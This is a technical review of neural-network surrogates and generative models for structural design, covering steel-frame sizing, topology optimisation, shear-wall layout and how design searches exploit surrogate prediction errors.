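Steel sections come in fixed sizes, which is a further difficulty because a choice from a list has no slope. Chang and Cheng used hard Gumbel-Softmax to handle this. In the forward pass, the program adds random noise to each section's score and picks the section with the highest result, so NeuralSim always receives a real section. In the backward pass, the program treats the choice as a smooth mixture of sections. But Robot never analysed a mixture, so the training data do not directly determine the slope between one section and the next.

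Accurate drift predictions do not guarantee accurate derivatives either. In a storey with 31 equal columns, doubling the stiffness of one column makes the storey only about 3% stiffer, a change close in size to NeuralSim's average error. But the errors for two nearly identical frames may largely cancel, so the derivative could still have the right sign. The paper does not compare NeuralSim's derivatives with changes in drift calculated in Robot.

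### What the loss rewards

The loss has four terms:

L = w₀ × mass + w₁ × drift + w₂ × variety + w₃ × entropy

- The mass term is the average mass of a member, from its length, cross-sectional area and density.
- The drift term averages LeakyReLU(|drift ratio| − limit) over the storeys. LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones to a small fraction.
- The variety term is 1 minus the share of members that use the six most common sections. It is zero when the frame uses six or fewer.
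- The entropy term keeps NeuralSizer's probabilities spread out during training. Without it, NeuralSizer settled within 50 iterations on a single section for every member.

Chang and Cheng fixed w₀ at 1 or 10 and let the training program adjust the other weights, so that a constraint had more weight while the designs kept violating it.

A building code applies the drift limit to each storey, but this loss applies it to an average over the storeys. Suppose the limit is 0.015 and LeakyReLU multiplies negative numbers by 0.01, a common setting. In a four-storey frame, a ground storey with a drift ratio of 0.0152 contributes +0.0002, and the other three storeys, at 0.005, contribute −0.0001 each. The average is negative, so the frame meets the constraint in the loss even though its ground storey exceeds the limit.

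NeuralSizer trained on 50,000 random skeletons in about 2.5 hours and could then size a frame in 10 milliseconds. The drift term ended below one millionth with the stricter drift limit, but was as high as 0.000064 with the looser one. That higher value could mean that every storey exceeds the limit by 0.3%, or that one in twenty exceeds it by 5%. The paper does not report how many buildings exceeded the limit.

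### Comparison with a genetic algorithm

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of designs, combines the better ones and makes random changes. Chang and Cheng used 100 designs per generation. The best five passed unchanged to the next generation, and the algorithm bred the other 95, with a 1% chance of changing each member's section at random. It scored designs with the same loss as NeuralSizer but kept the loss weights at their initial values.

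For a building with 622 members, the search completed only 30 generations in 24 hours when it used Robot to score the designs. With NeuralSim, 1,000 generations took about 30 minutes. The paper estimates that 1,000 generations with Robot would take up to two weeks. That estimate matches the average of 13 seconds per analysis, but at the 48 minutes per generation measured for this building, they would take about 33 days.

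Chang and Cheng then ran the algorithm on 20 buildings, starting once from random designs and once from NeuralSizer's proposals. Under the strict drift limit, NeuralSizer's proposals had a better mass score than the random start reached after 1,000 generations. Under the looser limit, the proposals achieved 83% of the random start's improvement, and the algorithm needed up to 128 generations to make up the rest. By the end of the runs, the mass score was lower when the algorithm started from NeuralSizer's proposals, by 7.4% under the strict limit and 4.2% under the looser one.

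This is good evidence that NeuralSizer provides a useful starting point, but weaker evidence that it can replace a well-designed search, because the genetic algorithm had to choose all 622 sections separately. Structural engineers who reviewed ten of NeuralSizer's designs found the choices natural but too sophisticated, since engineers usually give whole groups of members the same section. An algorithm that grouped members this way would have far fewer designs to search, but Chang and Cheng did not test one.

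### One engineer and one building

Chang and Cheng also gave a structural engineer 30 minutes to size the four-storey building by hand, with a drift limit of 0.025. The engineer produced five designs, and the first three met the constraints. The lightest of those three weighed 279 tons, while NeuralSizer's design weighed 257 tons, or 8% less. The engineer used three different sections, and NeuralSizer used all six.

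Both frames left about a fifth of the permitted drift unused, so a lighter valid frame probably exists. The trial used one engineer for half an hour, so it cannot show how the method compares with engineers in general. Chang and Cheng conclude only that NeuralSizer can save time by giving engineers a better first design.

The engineer's first design used the strongest section for all 188 beams, and the third used the lightest, with the same mix of columns. The ground storey's drift ratio hardly changed, from 0.0209 to 0.0208. This is odd, because in most frames of this kind lighter beams let the joints rotate more, and the building sways further. The solver model probably treated the floors as so rigid that the joints could hardly rotate. NeuralSizer also gave all 188 beams the lightest section. The engineers thought it reasonable that NeuralSizer put more steel into columns than beams, but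 in these data heavier beams bring almost no benefit.

### Strength, buckling and connections

The loss has no term for member strength. Robot's load cases included the combination of permanent loads and the weight of people that usually governs the strength of a floor beam, but Chang and Cheng saved only the drift ratios from the earthquake cases. The public *LSDSE Dataset*, which contains their 4,000 buildings, lists four drift ratios per storey and no forces or stresses. A network trained only on these results therefore cannot learn from solver data whether a beam would yield or a column would buckle. Connection design is also missing.

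A rough hand calculation shows why this matters. The weight that the engineer saved by changing the beams implies an average span of at least 9.4 metres. With the paper's own load factors, the floor slab, fittings and people come to about 13.6 kN per square metre. A beam supporting half of a 9.4-metre square bay on each side then has a bending moment of

13.6 × 9.4³ / 8 ≈ 1,400 kN·m

if its ends can rotate freely. The lightest beam section can resist about 540 kN·m. Rigid connections to the columns could cut the required resistance to about 700 kN·m, which is still too much for the steel alone. The concrete slab might add enough strength if it acted together with the beam, so the calculation does not prove that the frame would fail. But an engineer would have to settle the question before using the design, and might well choose heavier beams. The engineer in the trial picked the same beams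 under the same incomplete rules, so the 8% saving compares two frames that nobody had checked for strength.

### Which designs Robot checked

Most of the results for NeuralSizer depend on NeuralSim's own predictions:

| Result | Source of the drift ratios |
|---|---|
| NeuralSim's accuracy on 400 test buildings | NeuralSim, compared with Robot |
| NeuralSizer's scores for mass and constraints | NeuralSim |
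| Genetic algorithm on the 622-member building, 1,000 generations | NeuralSim |
| Genetic algorithm on the 622-member building, 24-hour runs | Robot |
| Genetic algorithm on 20 buildings, 1,000 generations | Almost certainly NeuralSim, given the time Robot would need |
| NeuralSizer's design in the trial with the engineer | Not stated |

The 24-hour runs are the clearest independent check. One of them started from NeuralSizer's proposals, so Robot analysed some of its designs, and they scored better than random ones. But this check covers only one building, and the paper reports the combined loss, not whether each storey met the drift limit.

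In the engineer's trial, the drift ratios in the two horizontal directions differ by about 1% or less for the engineer's own designs. For NeuralSizer's design, the second storey's ratios are 0.0172 and 0.0198, a difference of 15%, although square columns are equally stiff in both directions. An uneven arrangement of columns could twist the building and cause this difference, but so could errors in NeuralSim.

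Chang and Cheng say that NeuralSim remained accurate throughout NeuralSizer's training, but give no figures. The 97.36% was measured on frames with random sections, whereas NeuralSizer's frames are far from random, and any search tends to favour designs whose drift the simulator underestimates. Running Robot on the finished designs for the 500 evaluation buildings would have taken about two hours at its average speed.

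### The extrapolation test

To test NeuralSim outside its training range, Chang and Cheng trained one version on buildings of 1 to 10 storeys and another on buildings of 4 to 7 storeys, with the same number of training examples. They tested both on three groups of buildings:

| Trained on | Tested on | Drift error (× 10⁻⁴) | Relative accuracy | Pass/fail accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 storeys | 1–3 storeys | 6.09 | 98.09% | 95.01% |
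| 1–10 storeys | 4–7 storeys | 6.67 | 97.55% | 96.31% |
| 1–10 storeys | 8–10 storeys | 8.73 | 96.34% | 96.79% |
| 4–7 storeys | 1–3 storeys | 23.97 | 91.70% | 85.75% |
| 4–7 storeys | 4–7 storeys | 15.49 | 92.93% | 96.40% |
| 4–7 storeys | 8–10 storeys | 26.43 | 91.11% | 84.33% |

Chang and Cheng call this "strong generalizability" and argue that message passing captures how forces spread through a frame of any height. The relative accuracy gives them some support, since it falls by less than two percentage points when the version trained on 4 to 7 storeys is tested on lower and taller buildings.

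The narrower version compares much less favourably with the other version. Its drift error is 3.9 times as large on the low buildings and 3.0 times as large on the tall ones. Not all of this difference comes from extrapolation, because its error is also 2.3 times as large on buildings of 4 to 7 storeys, where it ought to have an advantage. The paper does not explain this. One possible cause is a poor training run, and repeated runs would have helped to separate that from the effect of building height.

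The pass/fail errors are the most serious problem for a design tool. The narrower version gets 3.6% of the verdicts wrong inside its training range, but 14% for low buildings and 16% for tall ones outside it. An optimiser that removes weight also tends to push storeys close to the limit, where verdicts are easiest to get wrong. The table does not separate unsafe storeys that pass from safe ones that fail, though the first mistake is far worse.

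NeuralSizer seemed to extrapolate better. A version trained on 4 to 7 storeys produced frames with a mass score 2% to 5% higher than the version trained on the full range, and its drift term stayed below one millionth. But these scores again come from NeuralSim, so they show that NeuralSizer's designs for buildings of other heights could perform well in the simulator, which is a weaker result than performing well in Robot.

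Later graph networks have done better on taller buildings. *StructGNN* (Chou and colleagues, 2024) adds a node for each floor and matches the number of message-passing rounds to the building's height. Trained on frames of 2 to 6 storeys, it has a reported accuracy of about 95% on frames of 7 to 9, compared with over 99% inside the training range. In *Graph Neural Networks for Fast Structural Analysis to support Interactive Design Decision-Making*, Kuo, D'Acunto and Smith trained on frames of 6 to 20 storeys and tested on frames of 21 to 25. The average displacement error rose from 8.0% to 9.7%, and the shear error from 7.0% to 10.7%. These averages suggest a gradual loss of accuracy, but they do not show how many frames end up on the wrong side of a code limit.

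### What followed

Newer simulators also predict some of what NeuralSim leaves out. StructGNN and the network from Kuo and colleagues both predict bending moments and shear forces, which an engineer needs for strength checks. *Efficient Full-Range Nonlinear Analyses of Structural Systems Based on Heterogeneous Graph Learning* goes beyond linear analysis with a network that predicts responses dependent on loading history.

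*Real-time design of architectural structures with differentiable mechanics and neural networks* (2024) also uses a design network, but replaces the learned simulator with a mechanics program that computes its own derivatives, so the gradients come from the equations of equilibrium. On masonry shells and cable-net towers, this method was about as accurate as direct optimisation and up to 10,000 times faster. However, it solves a different problem, finding a shape close to one the designer wants. Applying it to a building frame would require a differentiable solver for every check the frame has to pass.

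Autodesk applied for a patent on the two-network method, but its researchers also pursued a more conventional approach. *How automated, AI-powered structural engineering accelerates building design*, by Szkurlat, Komon and Carnovale, describes Project Kratos, an Autodesk program that lays out and sizes building structures. It combines rules from engineering practice with optimisation, and uses machine learning to predict the results of repetitive calculations. Carnovale, an engineer at the consulting firm WSP, says that its designs are easier to validate because it uses direct code calculations. Autodesk's researchers have since passed the work to the team behind Forma, the company's building-design software.

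Other researchers have used reinforcement learning, which trains a network by trial and error, to size steel frames within seconds, according to *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design* (2026). The same paper says data-driven design methods still cannot justify a particular choice or guarantee that a design meets every clause of a building code.

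## Networks that propose a structural layout directly

Some networks propose where the material in a structure should go, whereas NeuralSizer selects sections for beams and columns that an engineer has already placed. Most research on layout networks concerns topology optimisation, a method for working out which parts of a space should be solid and which empty under given loads and supports. For buildings, researchers have trained similar networks to draw the structural walls on a floor plan.

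### How topology optimisation works

The usual aim is the stiffest structure that a fixed amount of material allows. Engineers measure stiffness by the compliance, C = fᵀu, which is the sum of each load times the displacement at the point where it acts. For the two-storey frame in the first section, the compliance is 20 × 4 + 60 × 10 = 680 kN·mm. A stiffer frame would move less under the same loads, so a lower compliance is better.

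The most common method is SIMP (solid isotropic material with penalisation). It divides the space into small elements and gives each one a density ρ between 0 (empty) and 1 (solid). Heyrani Nobari, Picard and colleagues (2025), in *Optimize Any Topology*, write the stiffness of an element as

E(ρ) = E_min + ρᵖ(E_solid − E_min)

E_min is a tiny stiffness that keeps the equations solvable where there is no material, and p is usually at least 3. With p = 3, an element of density 0.5 uses half the material of a solid one but has only an eighth of its stiffness. Grey elements therefore use material inefficiently, so most elements end up nearly solid or nearly empty.

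The program usually starts with every element at the same intermediate density and runs the solver to find the displacements. From these it calculates, without running the solver again, how much the compliance would fall if each element became slightly denser. It then moves material from the elements where it helps least to those where it helps most, and repeats the process. A full optimisation takes 200 to 500 rounds, according to Heyrani Nobari and colleagues, and has to start again if the loads or supports change.

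### Learning from finished designs

On a regular grid, the densities form a grey-scale image, so researchers tried to skip the optimiser's iterations by using networks built for images. They run the optimiser on thousands of problems, then train a network to predict the final image from the loads, supports and volume of material. The trained network may need no solver runs, but then nothing checks whether the predicted structure can carry the load.

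Woldseth, Aage and colleagues (2022), in *On the use of Artificial Neural Networks in Topology Optimisation*, discussed 111 papers on machine learning in the field and concluded that researchers should give up on networks that propose a layout directly. Their main objection was to scoring designs by how closely they resemble the optimiser's picture. To show why, they took an optimised structure on a 32 × 32 grid and thinned two elements, so that its central bar was almost cut. The average density changed by only 0.14%, but the compliance rose by 13%. They then made every element either solid or empty, as a manufacturer would have to. The pictures of the cut and intact structures now differed by 0.39%, or about four elements out of 1,024, but the cut structure had a compliance of 199, compared with 66 for the intact one. Training that minimises the difference between pictures hardly penalises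 such a gap, and many of the published designs had disconnected members.

The example also shows why grey designs make comparisons unfair. The intact structure had a compliance of 90 in grey and 66 in black and white. If researchers compare a network's black-and-white design with the optimiser's grey one, the network's design can have about 27% lower compliance even if its layout is no better. Grey can also hide a fault, because a faint link that carries load in the calculation may disappear from the finished part.

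Many papers also left out the cost of training. Woldseth and colleagues use a break-even formula from earlier work:

τ = C_train / (C_SIMP − C_AI)

Here τ is the number of problems that users must solve before the network has saved any computation, C_train is the computation needed to prepare the network, and the other two terms are the computation needed for one design with and without the conventional optimiser. For a network that needs no solver runs, τ is roughly the number of training designs, and one team used 333,000 of them.

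There may not be that many suitable problems, since most of the networks worked on one small grid with nearly the same supports every time. The test problems usually came from the same narrow pool as the training problems. A program that only looked up the most similar stored design could do well on such a test, much like the crude rule for one-storey frames in the section on training.

Woldseth and colleagues also doubted that more data would solve the problem, because a small change in a load can change the best design. In their example, the optimiser produced a single vertical bar for a vertical load, with a compliance of 7.3. When they tilted the load by 0.01 radians, about half a degree, the bar's compliance rose to 1.6 billion, which means collapse. A design optimised for the tilted load had one extra thin bar and a compliance of 7.6.

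The conventional method produced the single bar, so the problem isn't limited to networks. Any method that optimises for one exact load can produce a structure that falls over under a slightly different one, so engineers optimise for several loads together. Still, the example shows how much precision the task demands, since one thin bar is the difference between a sound structure and a useless one.

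### Diffusion models and larger data sets

Heyrani Nobari and colleagues responded to the criticism of narrow problems with a much broader data set of about 2.2 million optimised two-dimensional structures, most with random proportions, supports and loads, including loads inside the domain. Their network, OAT, is a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise. During training, the program compresses each structure, adds noise to the compressed version and adjusts the network to recover the original, given the loads, supports and volume. To make a new design, OAT starts from pure noise and removes the noise in 20 steps. Different starting noise gives different designs for the same problem.

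On the field's usual benchmark, with one load and 42 arrangements of supports, OAT's average compliance was 1.74% above the optimiser's. An older network, TopologyGAN, had an average error of 48.5% but a median of 2.1%, so a minority of very bad designs accounted for most of its average. Heyrani Nobari and colleagues say they did not train OAT specifically for this benchmark. However, 194,000 of the 894,000 labelled examples used to train the diffusion model came from earlier data sets of the same restricted kind, so the 1.74% is weak evidence of how OAT handles unfamiliar problems.

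On the random problems, which are a harder test, 39% of OAT's designs failed, meaning that their compliance was more than double the optimiser's. Failures often occurred because OAT had not put material exactly where a load or support was. The average error of 8.2% on these problems excludes the failures, so it means little without the failure rate. The same applies to the mean reported in *Latent Space Diffusion for Topology Optimization* (2025), which excludes high-error samples.

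One remedy is to generate several designs and keep the best, which requires running the solver on each one. With eight designs per problem, OAT's failure rate fell to 21.5%. If every design had an independent 39% chance of failing, all eight would fail only about once in 1,800 problems. So the failures must be concentrated in certain hard problems, where generating more designs helps much less.

The other remedy is to run the conventional optimiser for a few rounds on the network's design. In *OAT3D*, Chen, Thiamchaiboonthawee and colleagues (2026) did this with a three-dimensional successor to OAT, trained on 501,865 structures with up to about a million elements each. For comparison, the table also includes NITO, an earlier network that Heyrani Nobari and colleagues retrained on their own data.

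| Network and test | Failures, network alone | Failures after 10 optimiser rounds | Average error of the rest after 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| NITO, random 2D problems | 60.0% | 16.4% | 3.6% |
| OAT, random 2D problems | 39.2% | 15.9% | 4.3% |
| OAT3D, random 3D problems | 42.4% | 6.5% (from the better of two designs) | 2.7% |

The first two rows suggest that much of the final designs' quality comes from the optimiser. NITO's raw designs were blurry and failed far more often than OAT's, but after ten rounds of optimisation the two performed almost equally well. Running ten rounds from a plain grey start would show how much either network contributes.

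For OAT3D, Chen and colleagues also count a design as a failure if the solver cannot analyse it or if it uses far too much material. Five more rounds cut the failures to 3.35% and the average error to 1.15%. They report that producing a raw design is 44.9 times faster than full optimisation on the same hardware, but reaching a similar compliance is only 3.65 times faster. Thin structures were the hardest, and the network failed three times as often when the material could fill only 5% to 10% of the space as when it could fill 20% to 30%.

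None of this removes the computation needed to prepare the network. Heyrani Nobari and colleagues calculate that it must be used about 2.32 million times to break even, meaning that it has saved as much computation as its preparation took. They reply that the data generation runs in parallel and that a shared network gives fast designs to people without large computers. This is a fair argument for a network with very many users, but it doesn't reduce the number of uses needed. Generating the OAT3D data took about 51,800 GPU-hours. If the network saves about 40 seconds per design of similar compliance, the break-even point is about three million uses after adjusting for the different hardware, and including the computation for training would raise it further.

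Later papers also address the criticism that comparisons are unfair. A network can lower its compliance by using more material than the problem allows. *Diffusion Transformers with Hybrid Conditioning for Structural Optimization* (2026) tests for this and finds no strong link between compliance error and extra material. The OAT3D results are less clear. Choosing the stiffest of 32 designs cut the average error to 18%, but it also moved the average volume from 4% below the target to 2% above it, so some of the gain came from added material.

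### Loads that the network has not met

Several newer networks receive extra information about how loads and supports interact. *Transformer-based Topology Optimization* (2025) supplies stress and strain energy fields alongside the loads. OAT3D instead uses an approximation that needs no solver run, and this cut its raw failure rate from 49.9% to 42.4%. In *TopoMamba*, Lou, Cheng and colleagues (2026) argue that existing methods capture load transfer poorly and therefore do badly on unfamiliar problems. They report better results from a network built around the relation between loads and supports.

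There is still little evidence on how these networks handle new kinds of load. The random test problems for OAT and OAT3D have new loads, but they come from the same generators as the training problems. *Physics-Informed Transformer for Real-Time High-Fidelity Topology Optimization* (2026) gives a single example in which a network trained only on loads at the edge of the domain was given a load in the centre. The network placed material sensibly along the load paths. It did worse when the requested volume fell outside its training range, placing too much material for low volumes and too little for high ones.

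### Drawing shear walls on a floor plan

Many high-rise buildings resist earthquakes with stiff reinforced concrete walls called shear walls. Their positions matter because the building can twist if the walls are concentrated on one side. *Constructing a personalized AI assistant for shear wall layout using Stable Diffusion* (2023) describes the usual design process as constant trial and error that often takes years of experience to master.

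Liao, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Automated structural design of shear wall residential buildings using generative adversarial networks*, proposed the first of a line of networks for this task known as StructGAN. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator draws a wall layout on the architect's plan, and the discriminator estimates whether a layout came from the generator or from an engineer. Training pushes the generator towards layouts that the discriminator cannot distinguish from an engineer's.

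Fei, Liao and colleagues (2022) point out in *Integrated Schematic Design Method for Shear Wall Structures* that such a network doesn't need written design rules, because it learns them from existing designs. But it also learns whatever is wrong or out of date in those designs. *自动优化-专家优化混合驱动的剪力墙结构智能设计数据增强方法*, a Chinese paper on improving the training data, rechecks 650 existing shear-wall designs against newer building standards, which include a minimum floor height of 3 metres. A program first repairs the failing designs where it can, and experts then work on the rest.

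Resemblance to an engineer's drawing is a poor measure of structural quality, for the same reasons as in topology optimisation. *基于生成对抗网络的框架结构平面整体布置方法*, which applies a GAN to the layout of building frames, selects its best network partly by intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by two drawings divided by the total area they cover together. Suppose a plan has 20 equal walls. Deleting one leaves an IoU of 95%, though the building may now twist badly. Moving all 20 sideways by half their thickness cuts the IoU to 33% but barely changes how the building behaves.

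StructGAN-PHY adds physics to the training. It uses a surrogate model to assess a layout's physical performance, according to the review *Computer-Aided Layout Generation for Building Design* (2025). *US 12626029 B2*, a patent on a physics-enhanced GAN for shear walls, describes two stages of training, one for drawing structural plans and one for improving their physical performance. The network takes the architect's plan as an image and the basic design conditions as text. Another program turns the network's output image into lines that engineers can use.

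The surrogate probably serves the same purpose as NeuralSim and has the same weakness. The second stage rewards layouts that perform well according to the surrogate, but the finished network can still propose a layout that exceeds a drift limit. An engineer still has to build a solver model from the drawing and analyse it.

All of these networks take the architect's plan as a fixed input, although moving a room might allow a much better structure. *Generative AI-driven architectural and structural engineering designs* (Wang and Liao, 2026) reports that research on designing the architecture and structure together is still limited, because the two fields represent their data differently and have different goals.

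### A network followed by an exact mechanical model

Rafael Pastrana and colleagues at Princeton took another route in *Real-time design of architectural structures with differentiable mechanics and neural networks*, the work on masonry shells and cable-net towers mentioned in the previous section. Their network doesn't output the final shape. It takes the shape that a designer wants and proposes a number for each bar, the force in the bar divided by its length. A conventional mechanical calculation, the force density method, then finds the positions of the joints at which all the forces balance:

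X = K(q)⁻¹P

Here q lists the forces per unit length that the network outputs, P the loads and X the joint positions. K is again a stiffness matrix, but the unknowns are now the positions. The forces per unit length therefore determine the shape, whereas in ordinary finite-element analysis the engineer supplies the shape and the solver finds the forces.

A two-bar arch shows why an error in the network cannot put the structure out of equilibrium. The supports are 10 metres apart, a load of 12 kN presses down on the joint in the middle, and both bars are in compression with the same ratio q of force to length. Each bar pushes the joint up with a force of q times the height h, so 2qh = 12. If the designer wants a height of 3 metres, q should be 2 kN per metre. If the network proposes 2.5 instead, the calculation returns an arch 2.4 metres high, which is the wrong shape but is in exact equilibrium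 under the load.

Pastrana and colleagues compared this design with two systems that replace the mechanical calculation with a second network. They averaged the results for 100 masonry shells:

| Method | Shape error | Unbalanced force |
|---|---|---|
| Two networks | 1.5 | 104.3 |
| Two networks with a physics loss | 3.1 | 0.6 |
| Network and exact mechanics | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Direct optimisation | 0.8 | 0.0 |

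The plain networks came closer to the desired shapes than the hybrid did, but only by ignoring equilibrium. Even the small imbalance left by the physics loss matters. By the paper's calculation, an unbalanced force of 1 kN would accelerate a thin shell with an area of 10 square metres at 2 metres per second squared.

All three systems were trained only on shells with two axes of symmetry. On fully asymmetric shells, the hybrid's shape error grew about tenfold but was still 2.5 times smaller than that of the networks with a physics loss, and its forces still balanced. Pastrana and colleagues built a tabletop model of one asymmetric shell from bricks, and it stood without glue or fasteners.

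A masonry shell will stand if compressive forces alone can balance the load while staying inside the shell's thickness, provided that the bricks do not crush or slide and the supports do not move. But the calculation covers only the load that the designer specified, which for these shells was their own weight. Snow on one side would require different forces to balance it, and those might not fit inside the shell.

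The method also works only for a fixed pattern of bars, so the network must be retrained for a different pattern or a finer division of the shell. It does not check strength, buckling or stiffness. In the two-bar arch, the network's error raises the compression in each bar from 11.7 to 13.9 kN, which might be too much for a slender bar. The two-storey frame in the first section was also in perfect equilibrium, but its upper storey exceeded the strictest drift limit.

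## How design search exploits prediction errors

Chang and Cheng measured an average error of 2.6% for NeuralSim on frames with randomly chosen sections. A design search instead compares many predictions and keeps the most favourable one, which may be favourable because the design is good or because the network's error makes it look better than it is. The prediction for the chosen design therefore tends to err in the design's favour more than the prediction for a typical test frame does, even if the network is as accurate as its test score suggests.

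Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse, a name from a 2006 paper by Smith and Winkler. The same thing happens in auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who overestimated most. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, where the winning bid averaged $10.01.

### The best of many predictions

Suppose a search compares n frames that all have the same true drift ratio t. The network predicts t + eᵢ for frame i, and the errors eᵢ are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s. The search picks the frame with the lowest prediction, which is the frame with the most negative error.

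To find the average size of that error, measure the errors in units of s and reverse their signs, so that favourable errors are positive. One error is below x with probability Φ(x), the cumulative normal distribution. All n are below x with probability Φ(x)ⁿ, so the largest of them has an average of

κₙ = ∫ x · nφ(x)Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

where φ is the normal bell curve and the integral runs over all values of x. On average, the network understates the chosen frame's drift by κₙs. Numerical integration gives κₙ = 1.54 for 10 frames, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. The last figure is easy to check roughly, because about one normal error in 1,000 exceeds 3.1s. The effect grows slowly after that, reaching 4.9s for a million frames.

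Now let the drift limit be 0.015 and the true drift ratio of every frame 0.0155, so that all of them should fail. If s is 3% of the true drift, or 0.000465, the search gives these results:

| Frames compared | Average understatement | Apparent drift of the best frame | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.0155 | 14% |
| 10 | 1.5s | 0.0148 | 78% |
| 100 | 2.5s | 0.0143 | over 99.9% |
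| 1,000 | 3.2s | 0.0140 | over 99.9% |

With 1,000 candidates, the search returns a frame that appears to be 7% inside the limit but is actually 3% outside it. Testing the network again on random frames would not reveal the problem, because its error on those frames is still 3%.

A pass/fail check selects favourable errors even when there is only one candidate. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) studies language models that accept or reject changes to themselves, but one of its calculations applies directly to design checks. If a design's true value is on the wrong side of the limit by one standard deviation of the prediction error, the design passes only when the error is favourable and large enough to make up the difference. Among the cases that pass, the average error is 1.53 standard deviations.

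### Shared errors and real differences

The derivation assumes that the errors are independent, which is rarely true of similar designs. Two frames that differ in one column give the network almost the same input, so they get almost the same error. If every pair of errors has correlation r, the search can select only on the part of the error that differs between frames, and the average understatement falls to κₙs√(1 − r). With r = 0.9 and 1,000 frames, the understatement is about 1.0s, about the same as for the best of four independent frames. The best frame in the example would then appear to have a drift of 0.0150, which is at the limit.

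The shared part of the error remains, however. If the network understates the drift of every frame with slender columns by 5%, a search for light frames will probably select one of them, no matter how few candidates it compares. *Decision System Engineering* makes the general point that when biases differ between candidates, the winner is selected partly because of its bias.

The derivation also assumes that the designs are equally good. If their true drifts vary with standard deviation τ, and both drifts and errors are normal, the formula in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* becomes

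average understatement = κₙs² / √(s² + τ²)

With τ = 2s and 1,000 frames, the chosen frame's predicted drift is too low by 1.4s instead of 3.2s. Its true drift is 5.8s lower than the average frame's, so the search does find a good design. But as a search converges, the remaining candidates become more alike, τ shrinks, and differences in error affect the final choice more.

Real errors may also include more large outliers than a normal distribution does, in which case the error in the best of 1,000 predictions would be larger than the table shows.

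### Following the slope of the error

A search that uses gradients can move towards favourable errors instead of waiting for them to turn up. The predicted drift is the true drift plus the error, so

slope of the prediction = slope of the true drift + slope of the error

A small prediction error can mislead the search if it changes quickly from one design to the next. Suppose that thickening a column's walls by 1 mm lowers the true drift ratio by 0.0001, while the network's error oscillates between +0.0002 and −0.0002 once every 4 mm. The error is at most about 1.3% of a drift ratio of 0.015, but its slope reaches 0.0002 × 2π/4, or about 0.0003 per millimetre, which is three times as steep as the true slope. Over part of each cycle, the network therefore predicts that thicker walls make the frame sway more, and the search can settle at a local minimum that does not exist in the solver's results.

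Prediction errors are easier to exploit when a design has many inputs. With d inputs, a small step in a random direction typically changes the error by only 1/√d as much as a step of the same length in the most sensitive direction. For a frame with 312 separately sized members, a step in the most sensitive direction changes the error about 18 times as much as a random one. A genetic algorithm that makes random changes would seldom find this direction, but a gradient search can move towards it immediately.

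Attacks on image classifiers work in the same way. In *Optimization by Directional Attacks*, Bouchet and Vidal (2025) changed a photograph of a dog by at most 0.01 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. The picture looked the same, but the network's classification changed from the correct breed, with 88% confidence, to "crane", with nearly 100% confidence. They then used the attack algorithm as a step in ordinary design optimisation, where it was unreliable by itself but made a conventional search faster. A method that efficiently improves a network's output can therefore also efficiently find inputs for which the network's prediction is wrong.

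The largest errors usually come when the search leaves the training range, because solver runs limit the model's error only near the training designs. In *Neural-Surrogate Co-Design of Aerodynamic Shape and Control*, Affinita, Xu and colleagues (2026) used gradients through a learned aerodynamic model to shape a glider's wing for a short landing. Without a constraint on the model's confidence, the search returned a landing score of 160 (lower is better), compared with 192 with the constraint. But the apparently better wing had an upper surface that crossed its lower one. The conventional solver failed at 92% of the operating points near its flight path, and the median model error at the rest was 13%, compared with 3.5% with the constraint.

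*Deep Physics Prior for First Order Inverse Optimization* (Yang, Azizzadenesheli and Ren, 2025) provides another example from outside structural engineering, a search for a porous material whose permeability would produce a given pressure field. A gradient search from a random start had a relative error of 88%. Starting from a generative network's proposal cut this to 13%, and confining the whole search to designs the network could produce cut it to 2.3%. But when the material could take only two permeability values, even the random start had an error of 5%. Limiting each input to realistic values probably leaves less room for bad designs.

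Removing weight also tends to move a structural search towards the edge of the training range. It pushes member sizes towards their lower limits, and a typical set of solver runs contains few designs with several sizes at their limits at once.

### Gaps found by re-analysis

*Simplified Swarm Optimization for Surrogate-Assisted Reliability Design* (Yeh, 2026) provides the clearest measurements from structural mechanics. Yeh studied a power module for electric vehicles, a stack of chips, solder, copper and ceramic that bends and cracks as it heats and cools. Yeh ran a finite-element model on 60 designs, which took 2.9 hours per design, and used 48 of them to train three surrogates, for warpage (how far the module bends), ceramic stress and solder strain. The search could vary three layer thicknesses and choose among four ceramics. Yeh then ran the finite-element model on 13 of the designs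 the search selected.

The table compares designs from two of the search algorithms. A negative error means the surrogate predicted too low a value, which made the design look better than it was.

| Output | R² on test designs | Error at designs balancing all three outputs | Error at designs chosen for this output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warpage | 0.99 | −0.5% and −0.7% | −1.1% and −0.8% |
| Ceramic stress | 0.31 | −16.5% and −13.4% | −26.3% and −26.0% |
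| Solder strain | 0.83 | +2.3% and +3.6% | up to 33% in size |

The errors in predicted ceramic stress were much larger for the designs chosen for low stress than for the balanced ones, as expected from selecting on predicted values. One chosen design had a predicted stress of about 9.6 MPa, below the 10.55 MPa of the best of Yeh's original 60 designs. The solver gave 12.99 MPa, 23% higher than the stress in that original design.

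The ceramic-stress surrogate was already poor before the search, as its test score showed. Cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the training data, gave a more reassuring R² of 0.81, so relying on it alone would have been misleading. The search also tended to choose designs near the thickness limits. For one algorithm, 82% of the final candidates had at least one layer within 1% of its minimum or maximum permitted thickness. Yeh also found that refining the mesh changed the computed ceramic stress by up to 16%, in either direction, so the exact size of the stress errors is uncertain. Warpage hardly depended on the mesh, and its surrogate remained accurate throughout the search.

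Design search with a surrogate can work well when the training cases cover the problem well. *A surrogate model for topology optimisation of elastic structures via parametric autoencoders* (2025) tested a surrogate on five new load cases that lay between its training cases. The final designs had 1% to 7% higher compliance than the conventional optimiser's and took fewer than half as many rounds on average. They also used less material in all five cases, which may account for some of the extra compliance.

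Test error can be misleading even without a design search. *Microstructure-Conditioned Surrogate Models for Graded Multiscale Optimization of Mycelium Composites* (2026) replaced the detailed material calculation in a bending-beam analysis with neural networks. The networks' test error did not fully predict the accuracy of the whole analysis, partly because the material states in the analysis differed from those in the test set.

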